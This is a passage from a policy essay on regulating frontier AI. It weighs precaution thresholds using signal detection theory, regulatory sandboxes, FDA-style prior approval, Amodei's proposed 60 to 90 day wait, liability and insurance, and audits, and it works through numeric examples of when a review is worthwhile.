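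Gardhouse and her co-authors think that the Act is poorly suited to AI agents, because lawmakers assumed that a system's risks would change little after release. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business. The first version lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The losses were trivial, but a regulator who had seen only the office results would have approved the system with too much confidence.

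### When to restrict, allow or wait

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) uses signal detection theory to work out how strong the evidence of harm must be before a regulator acts. Engineers first used the theory to judge whether a radar blip was an aircraft. Suppose a safety study gives each AI system a score. Harmful systems score higher on average, but some safe systems score higher than some harmful ones. The regulator picks a cutoff and restricts every system that scores above it. Lowering the cutoff lets through fewer harmful systems but delays more safe ones.

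The best cutoff depends on the ratio of the expected costs of the two errors:

R = (chance that the system is safe × cost of mistaken delay) / (chance that it is harmful × cost of mistaken approval).

It also depends on how well the study tells the systems apart. Let d′ be the gap between the average scores of safe and harmful systems, measured in standard deviations. If safe systems average 0 and both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, the best cutoff is

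d′/2 + ln(R)/d′.

When R is 1, the cutoff is halfway between the two averages. As R falls, so does the cutoff, until practically every system would fail. The regulator should then restrict the system without waiting for the study. If R is very high, practically every system would pass, so she should allow it at once. The study's result could change her decision only when R is between these extremes, in a zone Kaivanto calls "wait-and-monitor".

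With the benefit of 100 and loss of 9,900 from the release example, and the tolerance that Kaivanto uses in his illustrations, the zones depend on the chance of catastrophe as follows:

| How well the study discriminates | Allow at once | Wait and monitor | Restrict at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (d′ = 0) | below 1% | never | above 1% |
| Weakly (d′ = 0.2) | below 0.57% | 0.57% to 1.7% | above 1.7% |
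| Moderately (d′ = 1) | below 0.04% | 0.04% to 19% | above 19% |

If the study is uninformative, the regulator can only compare her estimate with the break-even probability of 1%. A more informative study makes it worth waiting for the result over a much wider range of estimates.

Kaivanto uses the case of a worthless study to explain why people take extreme positions on AI. Someone who distrusts all the research has no reason to wait for more of it. Such a person will want no restrictions if they put the chance of catastrophe at 0.9%, but a ban if they put it at 1.1%.

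Kaivanto also hopes to reconcile precaution with the "innovation principle", which European industry groups have promoted since 2013. It would require EU institutions to assess how each proposed rule affects innovation. Some critics see it as an attempt by lobbyists to neutralize precaution. Kaivanto argues that weak versions of the two principles are compatible, because both require regulators to weigh the harm from both kinds of error. That is true, but it makes both principles applications of expected value, and his model doesn't support giving catastrophes extra weight.

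The model also leaves out what is lost by waiting for a study. It shows when a study could change the decision, but the study may take too long to be worth it, and the regulator still has to decide whether people may use the system in the meantime. Kaivanto acknowledges that interest groups will dispute the figures used in the ratio.

### What a sandbox can test

Regulatory sandboxes let companies test products under a regulator's supervision, usually for a limited time and on a limited scale. Kaivanto thinks these limits can move a product out of the zone where the regulator should restrict it at once.

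Limiting the scale does not do this by itself. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 3% and the tests discriminate weakly, so the ratio is 0.33 and the regulator should restrict the system. A trial with a tenth of the users reduces the benefit from 100 to 10. If it also reduces the possible loss to a tenth, the ratio is still 0.33. But if the supervisors can stop the trial early enough to limit the loss to 400, the ratio rises to 0.81, which is in the wait-and-monitor zone. A sandbox is useful when it reduces the harm by a larger proportion than the benefit. The UK's medicines regulator runs one for medical devices that use AI, where doctors can check the results and stop a faulty trial. A sandbox would do little about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since one malicious user may be enough.

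Kaivanto also doubts that sandboxes suit general-purpose models, because such models have so many possible uses, good and bad, that nobody can list them all and estimate the loss from each error.

The AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one sandbox, originally by August 2026. Companies take part voluntarily and remain liable for any harm, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025). The authorities give advice and can temporarily relax some duties, such as record-keeping, if this does not endanger people's rights. A company can later use the report on its trial as evidence that it complies with the Act. In the economic models of sandboxes, by contrast, the regulator uses the trial to decide whether anyone outside it may have the product.

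Evidence about the effects of sandboxes comes mostly from finance. Giulio Cornelli and his co-authors found that firms that entered the UK's financial sandbox then raised about 15% more capital than comparable firms that had not entered. This suggests that sandboxes help young companies find investors, but it is not evidence that they protect customers.

### An FDA for AI

Under prior approval, a developer must satisfy an outside authority before releasing a system. Supporters want the authority to act before an irreversible release. They also expect developers to test better and fix problems sooner if they cannot sell a system until it is approved.

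In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell found that prior approval fits advanced AI poorly in several ways. A drug is a fixed substance, but a developer can update a model every few weeks, and its customers can retrain it or connect it to new tools. This makes it unclear what the authority would be approving, or when a change would require a new approval. The possible harms are also deeply uncertain and may spread to people who never use the model. Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

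China already requires companies to pass a security assessment and register many AI services before offering them to the public. Hundreds of services have done so, which counts against the prediction that any prior approval would stop an AI industry from growing. But the Chinese authorities are largely concerned with political and other banned content, so China's experience offers little evidence about whether prior approval prevents catastrophes.

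Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes a form of prior approval for the United States. It compares advanced models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before airlines can use them. A government agency or licensed private testers would check each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, or reverse its release. Amodei wants to confine this power to the four dangers and to protect companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

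Tests before release come too late for some of these dangers, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. In November, Amodei therefore proposed that companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that under his proposal, regulators could also block training and internal use, and an expert agency could set levels of ability that no model may exceed without matching improvements in safety. He did not suggest what those levels should be.

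### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the wait would allow more safety testing and better security. According to Diario TI, companies could use the model for safety work during this period, and an agency could extend the wait.

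This is much longer than the 14 days Anthropic is voluntarily trying out. If new models otherwise appeared every four months, the wait would lengthen the time between them by at most 50 to 75 percent. It would also limit a company to about six generations a year.

If the wait applied only to models at least 10% more capable than the one before, a company could make four successive improvements of 9% each and end up with a model 41% more capable without ever having to wait. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed the wait.

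They would also have to decide what happens when the three months run out. If the company may then go ahead unless the agency objects, the agency has to find any danger before the deadline. American drug regulators faced a similar deadline before 1962. If the agency can extend the wait until it is satisfied, the rule becomes a form of prior approval.

Mowshowitz supports mandatory tests and audits but doubts they would have much effect. The leading companies already test their models, and he expects that a company could technically comply with a reporting rule while revealing little, if it wanted to. Others think the whole plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently. No evidence of safety would be enough to allow an exception to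 a permanent ban. The ban would prevent every mistaken approval of such a system, but if a safe one became possible, people would lose all its benefits.

### Liability and insurance

Liability law lets a company release what it likes but makes it pay if its carelessness hurts someone. The company therefore has a reason to weigh the benefits of a release against the possible harm, and it usually knows more about its product than a regulator does.

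The incentive is too weak if the company could not pay for the worst result, and no court could make a company pay for human extinction. In the release example, a company that keeps the whole benefit of 100 and expects to pay for all the harm would release the system if the chance of catastrophe was below 1%. If it has only 2,000 in assets, it can't lose more than that, so it would accept a risk of up to 100 / 2,100, or almost 5%.

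Compulsory insurance can correct part of this. If the chance of catastrophe is 3%, an insurer that covers the full loss must charge at least 297, and the company will not release a system that earns it 100. But this works only if the insurer estimates the risk well. An insurer that believed the chance was 0.5% could charge as little as 49.5, and the release would go ahead.

Insured companies may also take less care, because the insurer pays for their accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers prevent more harm than this effect causes. Insurers can inspect a company, charge it more for taking risks or refuse to cover it. But some have set premiums too low in order to win customers, or encouraged companies to fill in checklists instead of becoming safer.

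Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, since customers are less likely to punish the company for them. He recommends that the law require the few leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialized insurer, preferably one they own jointly. The developers could then monitor each other, and no rival insurer could attract them with lower premiums and less scrutiny. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it did not fund the research. His evidence comes from other industries, so the benefit for AI is still a prediction.

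Amodei wants regulation as well as liability. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a company that obeys the new rules should still have to pay if it fails to take reasonable care. Liability protects the public when regulators approve something dangerous, and it gives companies a reason to look for dangers that the official tests miss.

### Audits and voluntary promises

Several American states require developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass such laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Illinois law, SB 315, also provides for audits. An auditor can establish whether a company did what it promised, which outsiders could not do for the delays of 2026. But a company that chooses its own safety standards can pass an audit by promising little.

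The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, has no legal force. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei notes that the accord also recommended steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. Such promises can take effect at once, whereas legislation may take years. Companies can also drop a measure that proves useless, but they can just as easily drop an effective one because it costs too much. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

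### Objections to prior approval

Writers at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market research group in Washington, want to regulate AI according to its use. Medical regulators would oversee AI that diagnoses patients, and financial regulators would oversee AI that approves loans. Those regulators know their fields, and a model that is safe for writing letters would not have to meet medical standards. This seems right for harms that come from an identifiable use. It doesn't help with criminals, who would use a model for hacking without seeking a regulator's approval. The EU has rules for both uses and models, which is probably necessary, even if the details are wrong.

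A second worry is that strict rules protect large companies from competition. When Anthropic published its proposals, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. A $20 million review is 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes the proposed law, tries to avoid this by exempting smaller developers. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and only if the company earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. This mostly answers the objection for start-ups, but not for a company just large enough to challenge the leaders. The exemption also reduces safety, because a small company may eventually be able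 to build a dangerous model cheaply.

Regulators can also be wrong. Amodei accepts that they often lack the information to make good decisions, and he thinks a detailed law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most important risks. He believes the dangers are now clear enough to test for. Governments can already block models without such tests, as the US government did with two of Anthropic's models in June. A law with published standards and a right of appeal could make these decisions less arbitrary.

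Prior approval can be worthwhile even if the regulator makes many mistakes. Suppose a system has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and releasing it without a review is worth 50, as in the release example. The delay from a review reduces the value by 10, and the review wrongly blocks 5% of safe systems. If it catches 80% of catastrophic systems, release after a review is worth about 75. If it catches only 20%, the value falls to about 45, which is worse than releasing without a review. The review has to catch more than about 30% to be worthwhile.

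The same review is not worthwhile for a safer system. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, releasing the system without review is worth 90, and even a review that caught every catastrophic system would reduce this to about 85. These figures support prior approval for the few models that pose the greatest danger and lighter rules for the rest. Nobody yet knows what share of dangerous models the available tests would catch.
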